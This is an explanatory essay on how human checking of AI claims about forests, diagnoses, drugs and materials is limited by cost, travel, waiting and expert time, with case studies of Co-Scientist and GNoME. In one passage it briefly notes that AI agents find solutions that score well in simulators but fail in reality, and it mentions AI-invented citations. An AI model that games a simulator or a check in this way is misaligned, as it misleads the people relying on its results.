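# Human checking of AI claims in the physical world: cost, sampling and incentives

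## What does it take to check an AI claim against the world?

AI systems now make large numbers of claims about the physical world. One reports from satellite images that someone has cleared a patch of forest, and another reports a tumour on a scan. Others predict that an existing drug will slow a disease, or report that a post breaks a platform's rules. Any of these claims can be wrong. Checking (or verifying) one means comparing it with evidence that does not come from the system that made it. A physical check needs a new observation of the world, such as visiting the forest, taking a biopsy, running an experiment or following the patient. Checking capacity is the number of checks that the available people and equipment can deliver in a month.

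Some things that look like checks don't provide outside evidence. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output, but the score comes from the same system. WorldCereal, a global map of cropland made from satellite data, includes a layer of these scores, and its makers warn that the layer "does not reflect actual accuracy". *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, quotes that warning with approval. It also rules out the common practice of comparing a new map with an older one. If similar models produced both maps, their agreement shows that they are consistent, but they may share mistakes.

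### Claims a computer can check

Some claims can be checked without going anywhere. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that tasks differ in how hard an answer is to check compared with how hard it is to find. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. But anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, and it would take years to learn whether it benefits a general population.

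Mathematical claims are among the easiest to check. A person or an AI system can write a proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Software is almost as easy to check. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer, but this shows only whether the program is correct for that input.

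Proofs are harder to check when they are about something outside mathematics. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, asked two AI agents to estimate the fish populations of an unstudied lake and to support the answer with a Lean proof. The agents could request surveys, and a simple simulation supplied the results. Lean accepted both agents' proofs. The longer proof had 428 lines, and a human scientist had to read the 97 that stated its assumptions and conclusions. Those lines contained everything that connected the proof to a lake, such as how likely a survey is to detect a fish that is present. If that assumption is wrong, the fish count will be wrong too, but Lean will still accept the proof.

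The proof assistant Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from given statements, but most scientific theories generalize from particular observations. As Medvedev and colleagues note, no amount of data can formally prove such a general claim unless the scientist adds further assumptions. More computing power does not remove this logical limit. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) notes that even when a machine can check a formal proof, confirming that the formal statement expresses what the physicist meant may still take substantial human effort.

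### Four kinds of claim

Claims about the world differ in what would count as evidence for them.

"This forest was cleared" is a claim about the present, so the evidence already exists, but the checker has to reach it before it changes. Sialelli and colleagues advise using a reference observation from the same period as the map, since a field can become a building site between the two dates.

Nobody can check the claim "This patient will die within a year" today, because it is about a future outcome. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, discusses agents that predict the results of clinical trials. The only way to learn a trial's result is to run the trial, but the prediction is meant to be useful before then. So these agents give reasons that a reviewer can inspect. The reviewer can confirm that the cited evidence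 exists and that the reasoning isn't obviously faulty, but a chest X-ray report can cite a genuine opacity and still reach the wrong diagnosis. Predictions about patients can be hard to check even after the outcome is known. If the claim is a probability, such as a 30% risk of death, one patient's outcome can't show whether it was right, so the checker needs many patients with similar scores. If doctors act on the warning, a patient may survive because of it, which makes a good prediction look wrong.

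"This drug stops fibrosis" (the build-up of scar tissue in an organ) is a claim about cause and effect. Some treated patients would have improved without the drug, so the checker needs to compare otherwise similar cases with and without it. The result applies most directly to whatever was compared, so a result from cells in a dish may not hold in patients.

The claim "this post is hate speech" is a judgement under a rule. The reviewer can already see the post, and there is usually nothing left to measure. Checking the claim takes a person who knows the rule, the language and the context, and two competent people may apply the same rule differently. Content moderation therefore differs from checking claims about forests and drugs, but it is still useful evidence about checking at scale, because platforms also have far more machine decisions than people can review. They also have to decide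 which cases a person sees, how long that person gets, and what to do when reviewers disagree.

A single AI output often combines several kinds of claim. "Someone illegally cleared this forest to plant cocoa" contains a present fact (the trees are gone), a judgement (the clearing broke the law) and a claim about motive that may need a second visit once something is growing. Ding and colleagues warn against failing to separate such claims, using the example of an AI system that schedules telescope observations. The follow-up observation confirms or refutes the decision to look, but nothing in the process checks the system's interpretation of the resulting spectrum. People tend to give that interpretation more credence because the decision was checked.

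### Grades of evidence, from cheap to dear

The existing record, such as the paper, the patient's file or the original data, is usually the easiest evidence to check, but checking it still takes work. According to Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, a reader judging whether a scientific paper's claims hold must find the central claims, locate the evidence for each one, recover unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claims. Every new reader has to repeat this work. Rereading is also limited by what was recorded. In physics experiments, later analysis cannot recover information that the detector never captured (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*). Similarly, if clouds covered a forest during a satellite pass, rereading the image won't show the forest.

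A better image costs more and is often enough to check a claim. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) tested a machine-made map of farmland in Maine by having two people independently examine 385 random points in high-resolution aerial and satellite pictures, without seeing how the official US crop map had labelled them. They agreed on 91.2% of the points. For 28 of the 34 disputed points, the final label came from whichever reader had recorded more confidence. The other six needed a joint second look at images from several years and, where available, street-level photographs. This agreement is fairly good, since Sialelli and colleagues cite disagreement of 30% or more between image readers in other work. Some claims can't be checked from images, however detailed. For WorldCereal, several experts checked each of 50,000 random sites for cropland using imagery, but they could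 not tell from above which crop was growing. Nobody can read the height of a forest canopy from an ordinary picture either.

Someone then has to visit the site. For *Satellite-based high-resolution maps of cocoa planted area for Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana* (2022), several teams set out to visit more than 2,000 random locations around ten cities in Côte d'Ivoire. Where they could, they walked the boundary of each plot and reported what share of it was cocoa and what else grew there. A plot counted as cocoa if the share passed 50%. This evidence was still partly an estimate by eye. The campaign took more than six months, or roughly 75 plots a week across all teams.

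An experiment goes further than a visit, because the checker changes something and measures the result. Ding and colleagues describe automated laboratories that make thin films from recipes proposed by software and then measure their electrical properties. If the model predicted that a film would conduct well and the measurement shows otherwise, the measurement overrides the prediction. But it shows only that this sample has this property. Finding out whether the result extends to other recipes, or to the use someone has in mind, takes more experiments.

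Checks that require long follow-up are the slowest. Checking a claim about one-year survival takes a year, and checking a claim about a slow disease or a growing forest may take ten.

This ranking goes by typical cost, and the more expensive grade isn't always better for a given claim. If land was cleared in 2021 and farmers have since replanted it, a sharp photograph from 2021 is better evidence of the clearing than a visit today.

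### What one check costs

Checking an AI claim against the world mainly takes travel, expertise, instrument time and waiting. National land surveys are a good example because they have sent people to randomly or regularly spaced points for decades and published some of the costs.

Travel can cost more than the rest of a check. The USDA Forest Service (2019) put the cost of a field plot in interior Alaska at $8,000 to $10,000, which it attributed to complicated logistics and a lack of transport. Twenty years earlier, its *FIA Annual Report 1998* (1998) gave figures of about $2,000 per plot in the gentle terrain of the South and North Central states, over $4,000 in the Interior West, where harsh weather shortens the field season, and nearly $5,000 in the Pacific Northwest, whose figure included work in Alaska. The 1998 figures cover the whole programme, including planning and reporting, so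 they aren't exactly comparable with the later one, but the effect of terrain is clear. Surveyors respond by visiting hard-to-reach places less often. Until 2015, the European Union's land survey limited costs by not sending surveyors to points above 1,500 metres or far from a road, according to Eurostat's *LUCAS*. The US inventory includes remote land, but *Inventory Measurement Rates Lag in Wilderness Areas Across the Western USA* (2025) found more missing and late measurements in wilderness than on other federal land.

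Checking a claim in the physical world can take a lot of experts' time. Czaplewski (1999) reported that a two-person crew could measure one forested plot in a day. The US inventory then had 120,500 forested plots, so measuring them all once would take about 241,000 person-days. By contrast, the same inventory could classify 9.4 million plots into a few broad types from high-altitude photographs.

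Even an expert on site can't see some properties, and checking those adds the cost of instrument time. According to the USDA Forest Service, crews in the US inventory collect soil on a subset of plots and send it to a laboratory for chemical analysis. The European survey also limits its soil work. Eurostat lists 200,000 points for the 2022 field survey, which ran from March to September in 27 countries, but only 41,000 soil points.

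Waiting differs from the other three because hiring more people doesn't shorten it. A second crew doubles the number of plots measured in a week, but a one-year outcome still takes a year. But waits can overlap, so following a thousand patients for a year takes no longer than following one, although someone still has to keep track of them all.

What a check mostly requires depends largely on the kind of claim. Checking a satellite alert mostly takes travel, and checking a prognosis mostly takes waiting. A proposed drug requires skilled staff and laboratory equipment before it can be tested in patients. Checking a moderation decision takes only a reviewer's time, but that time adds up over a million decisions.

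### Scoring the system

A single check shows whether one claim was right. Judging how good the system is takes many checks, scored against a reference standard, which is the evidence that the checkers treat as the truth. The reference standard can itself be wrong. In the Maine study, the official crop map, which had supplied the labels for training the model, agreed with the human readers at only 91.7% of the points.

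To illustrate the basic measures, suppose an AI system examines satellite images of 100,000 forest sites and flags 2,000 as cleared. Suppose also that we know the true state of every site, though in practice we never do.

| | Really cleared | Not cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 490 | 97,510 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,090 | 97,910 | 100,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. Doctors call it positive predictive value, and map-makers call it user's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 1,600 out of 2,090, or about 77%. Machine-learning researchers call it recall, and map-makers call it producer's accuracy. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that the system leaves unflagged, here 97,510 out of 97,910, or 99.6%. *Prevalence* is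 the share of all cases that have the condition, here about 2.1%.

Overall accuracy, a popular measure, is nearly useless when prevalence is this low. The system is right about 99,110 of the 100,000 sites, or 99.1%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 97.9%. Sialelli and colleagues warn map-makers about this problem and ask them to report precision and sensitivity for each class of land.

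In practice, these figures come from a sample of sites, so they have a margin of error, usually given as a *confidence interval*. The Maine map matched the readers' agreed labels at 95.3% of the 385 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92.7% to 97.0%. Here, 95% confidence means that if someone drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true figure.

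Suppose inspectors visit all 2,000 flagged sites and find 1,600 clearings. They now know that the system's precision is exactly 80%, but they have learned nothing about its sensitivity. Their results would be the same whether the system had missed 49 clearings elsewhere (97% sensitivity) or 4,900 (25%). To tell these cases apart, somebody must visit sites the system did not flag. Only one unflagged site in 200 is a clearing, so inspectors who choose among them at random will make about 200 visits for each missed clearing they find. At the cost of visiting a plot in interior Alaska, that is $1.6 million to $2 million per missed clearing.

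## When does checking become the limiting step?

Finding each missed clearing costs $1.6 million or more, so nobody will look for many of them. Several recent papers argue that this is becoming normal, because AI systems make claims at almost no cost while a physical check costs about as much as it always did. The number of available checks therefore determines how many claims anyone can rely on.

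Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems for research, apply this scarcity argument to science in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They expect the cost of producing another hypothesis to approach zero, while the cost of testing it stays the same unless laboratories get heavy investment. Without that investment, they write, automated ideas will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

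Some of their reasons would hold however good AI became. A crop bred to survive drought has to grow for at least one season in several climates before anyone knows whether it survives drought. Drug trials need volunteers, and AI may make them harder to find, because more finely tailored treatments leave fewer suitable patients for each trial. Better software hasn't made drugs cheaper to develop so far. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubles every nine years.

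Tomašev and colleagues also consider two cheaper substitutes for physical checks and find both inadequate. Existing records, such as patient files, show correlations under past conditions but don't establish causes. Simulations let a researcher intervene and watch the result, but AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator and fail outside it. They would use simulations to filter out bad ideas before the physical test, not to replace it.

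The scarcity argument also assumes that a claim is worth little until someone has checked it. This is true of a new drug, but in much of the economy people use AI output without checking it. The most developed version of the argument is about what happens when they do.

### Two costs and the gap between them

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI gradually becomes able to do almost any task. The model ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so it falls as computing power grows. A firm automates the task once this cost drops below a human wage.

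The cost to verify the result follows a different formula:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out how something turned out. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an experienced checker can often foresee the outcome, but experienced checkers also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience charges three times as much, the check costs one and a half times as much. Someone verifies the task only if the check costs less than the firm will pay.

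The two conditions divide all work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper to automate than to hire** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Cheaper to hire than to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

If machines can affordably do 70% of tasks and people can affordably verify 40%, there is a gap of 30 percentage points, which Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap. They expect it to widen. More computing power raises the first number, and the second may fall because people become experts by doing the routine work that machines are now taking over. In the simplest version of the model, halving the hours that people spend on such work and on deliberate practice eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of every check if wages stay the same.

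Catalini and colleagues predict that a shortage of checks will lead to unchecked use of AI rather than hold it back. A firm that deploys unverified AI keeps the savings and shares the harm with everybody else, so deploying it is often profitable. In the model, harm equals the volume of AI work, times the share that nobody verified, times how far that work departs from what people wanted. If we read the last factor as an error rate, then a million pieces of work, 60% of them unverified and 5% of those wrong, would put 30,000 wrong pieces into use. Murray gives software as an example in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article about the model. AI tools write more code than any reviewer can get through, and companies often release it anyway.

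Catalini and colleagues assume the shape of both cost curves and don't estimate them from data, so the widening gap follows from their assumptions. They also seem to overstate the cost of delay for many physical checks. Their formula includes the expert's wage for the whole wait, because they hold that the expert is responsible for the outcome until it arrives. But waits can overlap, so a clinic that follows many patients at once doesn't pay a doctor's full salary for each of them.

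A bigger difficulty is that "too expensive" can mean two different things. A task falls in the runaway risk zone when a check costs more than the firm will pay. This can happen because experts are scarce, or because the firm chooses not to hire available experts when other people will bear the harm. Catalini and colleagues allow for both, and expect firms to keep hiring experts where failure would hurt the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Where firms leave available experts unhired, training more of them would change little, because checking capacity isn't the bottleneck, but making firms liable for the harm could change a lot.

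### What share of claims gets a check?

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a simpler formula. They wrote it for peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, but it applies wherever claims arrive steadily and checkers have limited hours:

verification pressure = claims per period × cost per check ÷ checking capacity

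If the pressure is 1 or less, checkers can check every claim. Above 1, the share they can check is 1 divided by the pressure. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 claims a month, each check takes 5 hours, and the checkers have 2,000 hours a month, about what twelve full-time people can work. The pressure is 10,000 × 5 ÷ 2,000, or 25, so they can check 4% of the claims. If the system then makes 20,000 claims a month, they can still check only 400, or 2%. Checking all of the original 10,000 would take 50,000 hours a month, or more than 300 people.

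You et al. adjust the time per check for how decisive the evidence is. A 5-hour check that is only half as decisive as needed counts as a 10-hour check, which doubles the pressure from 25 to 50. A quick simulation can therefore be an inefficient way to check a claim about the world, and a proof that takes months to read can be worth the time.

Scarce checks may also make the claims worse. In the model, an author divides effort between being right and looking right, and looking right benefits the author only when nobody checks. At a 4% checking rate, it keeps 96% of its full return. If that return exceeds the gain from the first bit of effort at being right, a rational author makes no effort to be right. Real authors have other motives, including reputations that build up over a career, so this complete collapse is best treated as a limiting case. Ma also worries about relying on better AI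 to restore the balance, because better writing tools let one person produce many more plausible papers, while somebody has to apply better checking tools to each paper in turn.

Some evidence from research and software fits this picture, though not perfectly. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained invented citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The reviewers could have looked up any of the references, but they had too many papers to check them all. Cao also describes cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers pay outsiders to report security flaws, but in 2025 only about 5% of the reports were valid, so they had to read about 20 to find one real flaw. AI had generated about 20% of the reports.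 Even if all of those were invalid, only about 6% of the others were valid, so AI can't be the main reason for the low rate.

A pressure of 25 can be manageable if the checkers only want to know how often the system is wrong. If the error rate is about 20%, checking 400 randomly chosen claims would estimate it to within about four percentage points, and the estimate would be nearly as precise if the system had made a million claims. But if each claim leads to an operation or a fine, the 9,600 people whose cases nobody checked can't learn from the error rate whether the claims about them are right. Checking capacity is most likely to be the limit when each claim needs its own check.

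### How much faster can a project go?

The pressure formula is about the number of checks. How long each check takes sets a separate limit, because a project can't finish until its slowest necessary step is done.

*Amdahl's law*, a rule from 1960s computing, gives the size of this limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI. If some share of a project's time can't shrink, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by that share. For example, if testing takes 60% of a project's time, making everything else instant speeds the project up 1.67 times (1 ÷ 0.6), so ten months become six. Making everything else ten times faster gives most of that gain, a speed-up of 1.56 times.

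Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, consider a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of experiments. If AI makes the thinking and writing a hundred times faster but the experiments don't speed up, the project still takes 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. Hebenstreit and colleagues assume that 3 of the 12 experimental months are biological waiting, such as the time cells take to grow, and that automation could make the other 9 months 25 times faster. The project would then take 3.6 months, including the 3 months of waiting. However, the 25-fold figure is based on the more impressive results in the literature, and seven of the eight senior researchers they surveyed thought it was too high for running experiments.

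The same eight researchers described their own projects, which took six years on average. Experiments took only 27% of that time. If the experiments had taken just as long but everything else had been instant, the projects would have gone about 3.7 times as fast, so testing limited these projects less than the 60% example suggests. But the other 73% includes peer review, which is also a kind of checking, and approval by ethics committees.

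None of this limits how many projects can run at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions *Gustafson's law*, the 1988 observation, made in reply to Amdahl, that people often use extra computing power to take on more work rather than finish the same work sooner. Physical tests can also run in parallel, so slow tests delay each answer but don't reduce the number of answers unless there is a shortage of tests.

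### More finds from the same tests

AI can produce better claims as well as more of them, though the scarcity argument has so far dealt mainly with the increase in number. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests a month, and 2% of the candidates it tests turn out to be real. It confirms two finds a month. If better AI raises this hit rate to 10%, the laboratory confirms ten with the same staff and equipment.

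Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse this trade-off mathematically, for AI systems that generate candidates, check them, keep the ones that pass and learn from them. When real finds are rare and every candidate gets a check, the expected number of finds is roughly

budget ÷ (cost of generating + cost of checking one candidate) × chance that a candidate is new, real and passes the check

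This example assumes that the budget is $100,000, that each candidate costs $1 to generate and $999 to check, and that the check is always right. The table shows what three improvements would do, in rounded figures.

| Change | Candidates checked | Confirmed finds |
|---|---|---|
| None (2% hit rate) | 100 | 2 |
| Generating becomes free | 100 | 2 |
| Checking costs half as much | 200 | 4 |
| Hit rate rises to 10% | 100 | 10 |

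Generating candidates more cheaply has no effect here, as the scarcity argument predicts. But the largest gain comes from better candidates, and it requires no extra checking.

The higher hit rate could come from proposing better ideas or from screening ideas before anyone tests them. Suppose an AI system generates 10,000 candidates, of which 200 are real, and a computer screen passes half of the real ones and about 9% of the others. That leaves about 1,000 candidates, 100 of them real, and raises the hit rate from 2% to about 10%. The screen discards half of the real finds, but the laboratory could not have tested all 10,000 candidates anyway. Generating many candidates still helps here because it gives the screen more to choose from. Avestimehr and colleagues note that there is no general rule for dividing a budget between generating and checking. The best split depends on how well the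 screen predicts which candidates are real.

Tomašev and colleagues emphasize that laboratories are scarce, but they recommend the same approach. They would evaluate ideas by computer first, then in small studies, and only then at full scale. They also see a role for experienced scientists, who can often tell that an experiment won't work before anyone pays for it.

The counter-argument has limits. Finding out whether the screen works takes test results, including some for candidates it rejected. The hit rate can also fall again, because easy discoveries come first, and as they run out a larger share of new candidates is false. Avestimehr and colleagues show that a test with a fixed error rate then becomes less and less trustworthy. Suppose a test passes every real candidate but also 5% of the false ones. With a 10% hit rate, 100 tests pass 10 real candidates and 4 or 5 false ones. With a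 2% hit rate, they pass 2 real candidates and about 5 false ones, so most of the candidates that pass are false. Keeping the results reliable would take more accurate checks, which usually cost more, while real finds are becoming rarer.

As an AI system improves, people checking its claims find more discoveries per check but fewer errors. If 20% of the claims are wrong, an inspector who picks claims at random finds an average of one error in every five checks, and if 2% are wrong, one in every fifty. This is mostly good, since fewer people suffer from uncaught errors. But a system that makes a million diagnoses a year with a 2% error rate still makes 20,000 wrong ones, and each takes ten times as many checks to find as it would at a 20% error rate. The hit-rate argument is therefore strong for drug candidates and new materials, where people can ignore whatever they haven't tested, but weaker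 for diagnoses and moderation decisions, which take effect whether or not anyone checks them.

### How to tell whether checking is the limit

If checking is the limiting step, claims should queue up while the checkers work at full capacity. The share checked should fall as the number of claims rises, and the price of a check should go up as more people compete for the same experts and equipment. Each of these signs can mislead on its own.

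A queue may come from poor scheduling. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer works only about six hours per round, according to other research. Most of the 17 weeks is spent waiting for people to agree to review, find a free afternoon or answer an email. Either more reviewers or a stricter deadline might shorten the wait.

People may check a smaller share of AI claims because checking isn't worth the cost. In Cao's formula, a check is worthwhile only if its ability to tell good work from bad, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds its cost. Cao uses lawyers as an example of how penalties can change the result. After courts punished lawyers for filing AI-invented citations, checking a brief became less costly than risking a sanction, and Cao reports that lawyers now check. The evidence is the sanctions rather than a count of how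 often lawyers check, but if Cao is right, lawyers were able to check all along.

Prices need to be compared with earlier trends. Drug development was getting more expensive long before current AI systems, so its rising cost isn't evidence that AI has produced more drug candidates than trials can handle. Some physical checks have become much cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues point out, for example, that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

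A more direct test is to add checking capacity for a while and see what changes. If checking is the limiting step, the extra checks will produce more confirmed finds or corrected errors. Otherwise, they will mostly lengthen the list of confirmed claims.

| Limit | What one would see | Effect of adding checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking capacity | Busy checkers, growing queues, a falling share checked, rising prices | More finds confirmed and more errors corrected |
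| Willingness to pay for checks | Checkers with spare hours; more checking when penalties rise | Little, unless someone pays them |
| Money to act | Confirmed problems that wait for funds | More confirmed problems |
| Authority to act | Inspectors who can prove a violation but can't stop it | More proven violations |
| Demand | Confirmed results that nobody uses | More unused results |

Limits other than checking are common in the physical world. If a gas company ignores a methane alert it doesn't dispute, a second measurement won't get the leak fixed. A chemist may confirm that a predicted material exists but find that no manufacturer has a use for it.

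When checking becomes easy, the cost of computing can become the limiting step instead. Proof assistants such as Lean have made checking easy in parts of mathematics and computer science, which according to Tomašev and colleagues removed a critical bottleneck. But they note that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took a large and expensive deployment of AI agents.

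## How many AI-generated scientific claims get a laboratory test?

Outside mathematics and computer science, checking whether an AI system's idea is right usually takes an experiment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) presents a version of the scarcity argument to policymakers and research funders. It argues that AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as databases, have made it easy to generate ideas but not to test them, and that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities.

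The essay asks funders to relieve this shortage by investing in existing public laboratories and opening them up, for example by renting bench space to researchers with a prediction to test. It asks them to speed up the development of automated laboratories too. Google DeepMind also warns governments not to treat AI as a reason to spend less on science. It has set up its own laboratory in the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays some independent scientists to test ideas from its agent Co-Scientist.

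Google DeepMind has a commercial interest here, since it makes Co-Scientist and the same essay asks governments to help pay for scientists' access to agents. But people with other interests also say that testing is slow. Cory-Wright, who works at a university, makes much the same argument in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, agrees that physical work limits the speed of research, but gives paperwork equal emphasis. Extra bench space wouldn't shorten the 12 to 18 months a grant takes from application to award, or the additional months it takes to get approval for work with patients or animals.

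None of the three includes a count of AI-generated ideas waiting for a test, so the numbers have to come from individual projects, such as the liver study that Google DeepMind uses as its main example.

### Five targets for liver fibrosis

Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, criticizes them and ranks them in a tournament. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis.

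The team asked Co-Scientist how scarring might depend on epigenetic changes, which alter how active a gene is without altering the gene itself. Co-Scientist suggested three targets for drugs to block. For comparison, Peltz chose two others from the literature. One of these, a protein called EZH2, had good support because drugs that block it had reduced scarring in two kinds of mice.

The team then tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, which are tiny pieces of human liver-like tissue grown from stem cells. A growth factor makes the organoids scar, and the cells that produce the scar tissue glow under a microscope. The researchers added each drug with the growth factor and measured how much scarring developed.

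| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Less scarring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | Yes, with all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No, and it was toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No |

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes the experiment as a test of five drugs, two of Peltz's and three of Co-Scientist's, but there were seven drugs for five targets. Four of Co-Scientist's five drugs succeeded, but three of those four block the same protein, so it's fairer to count targets. Co-Scientist succeeded on two of its three targets, and Peltz on neither of his two.

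Five targets are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five work and neither chooser has any skill, there is a 3 in 10 chance that both working targets are among Co-Scientist's three. With two successes in three tries, Co-Scientist's long-run hit rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval).

The evidence about each drug is much stronger. Guan and colleagues analysed images of 16,333 organoids across all their treatments, so vorinostat almost certainly reduces scarring in these organoids. But comparing the two choosers would require testing more targets rather than more organoids.

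It's less clear what the result means for patients. The organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. They also received the drugs at the same time as the trigger, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, but many patients already have scars when treatment begins. Google DeepMind reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response, but that figure refers to changes in how the cells package their DNA, not to the amount of scar tissue.

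Vorinostat had already reduced liver fibrosis in rodents, though Guan and colleagues call the earlier evidence very limited. Animal evidence also supported drugs against EZH2, but the one tested here failed in the organoids. Either the mice or the organoids are a poor guide to how these drugs work in patients, and only a trial in patients would show which. Guan and colleagues note that many fibrosis drugs with promising early results have failed in such trials.

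### Thirty leukaemia candidates, five tests

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes about 78,000 possible pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, they showed the 30 top-ranked candidates to cancer specialists, who chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

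Five of the 30 shortlisted candidates were tested, and nobody knows how the other 25 would have done. The 60% hit rate reflects selection by both Co-Scientist and the specialists. Some of the five had also been studied before. One of the successes, binimetinib, had helped only a little in an earlier trial in heavily pretreated leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

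In a second round, the team asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia and gave it no human feedback. Experts picked three drugs from its list, and one, KIRA6, worked. That is a lower success rate than the first round's three in five, as one would expect if untried ideas are riskier, but with eight drugs in all the difference could easily be chance.

Whether KIRA6 worked depends on the cells tested. It reached half of its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one line of leukaemia cells and at 180 nanomolar in non-cancerous comparison cells, so there may be a dose that harms that cancer and spares healthy cells. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, which is more than enough to affect the comparison cells.

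The team also tested seven drug combinations in two cell lines. The drugs mostly strengthened each other in one line, but some interfered with each other in the other. Together with eight single drugs, this makes 15 candidates tested in the leukaemia work.

Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and measured its progress with Elo ratings, a scoring method from chess. A hypothesis gains points when Co-Scientist's own ranking agent ranks it above another, so the ratings are the system's assessment of its own work. The paper reports laboratory evidence for three problems: leukaemia, liver fibrosis and a question about bacteria. Gottweis and colleagues say that large-scale experimental validation was infeasible because it takes too much time and money, and they call the validation they did preliminary.

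The bacterial question needed no new experiment. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of genetic elements that can carry antibiotic resistance spreads between species of bacteria. They hadn't yet published the answer when they put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first matched theirs. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had had access to the laboratory's computer, and Google said no. This kind of check is cheap and strong because the evidence already exists and the system hasn't seen it. But it only works for questions that somebody has already answered, so it can't reduce a backlog of untested ideas.

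These results support fairly narrow claims. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests describing the leukaemia work by saying that Co-Scientist generated candidates, and that some of those selected by experts were active against particular cell lines. Such a result goes beyond an untested idea but is much less than a new treatment. The same is true of the drug that Robin, an agent from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, suggested for a common cause of blindness. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the treatment still needs preclinical tests and clinical trials.

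Laboratories may also test something slightly different from what the system proposed. According to a reader's comment under Blekhman's essay, the scientists working with Robin replaced the cells it had specified with ones that were quicker to get. The same reader suggests testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones, which would show whether the ranking helps.

### 381,000 crystals

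The gap between claims and tests is far wider in materials science. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. The team found 2.2 million structures that looked stable when compared with earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 still looked stable once the team also compared the new structures with each other.

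Here, a crystal is "stable" if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. Merchant and colleagues estimated the energies with density functional theory, a standard approximate method. They report that these calculations confirmed more than 80% of GNoME's predictions of stability, a check that didn't require making any crystals.

Other researchers, who weren't testing GNoME, had made 736 of the 381,000 structures, or about one in 520. Merchant and colleagues started from databases as they stood in March 2021 and later looked for matches among crystals that chemists had made independently. The matches are therefore good evidence that GNoME can find real crystals. They don't establish its hit rate, because the database of known crystals doesn't list failed attempts and chemists had never tried to make most of the other structures.

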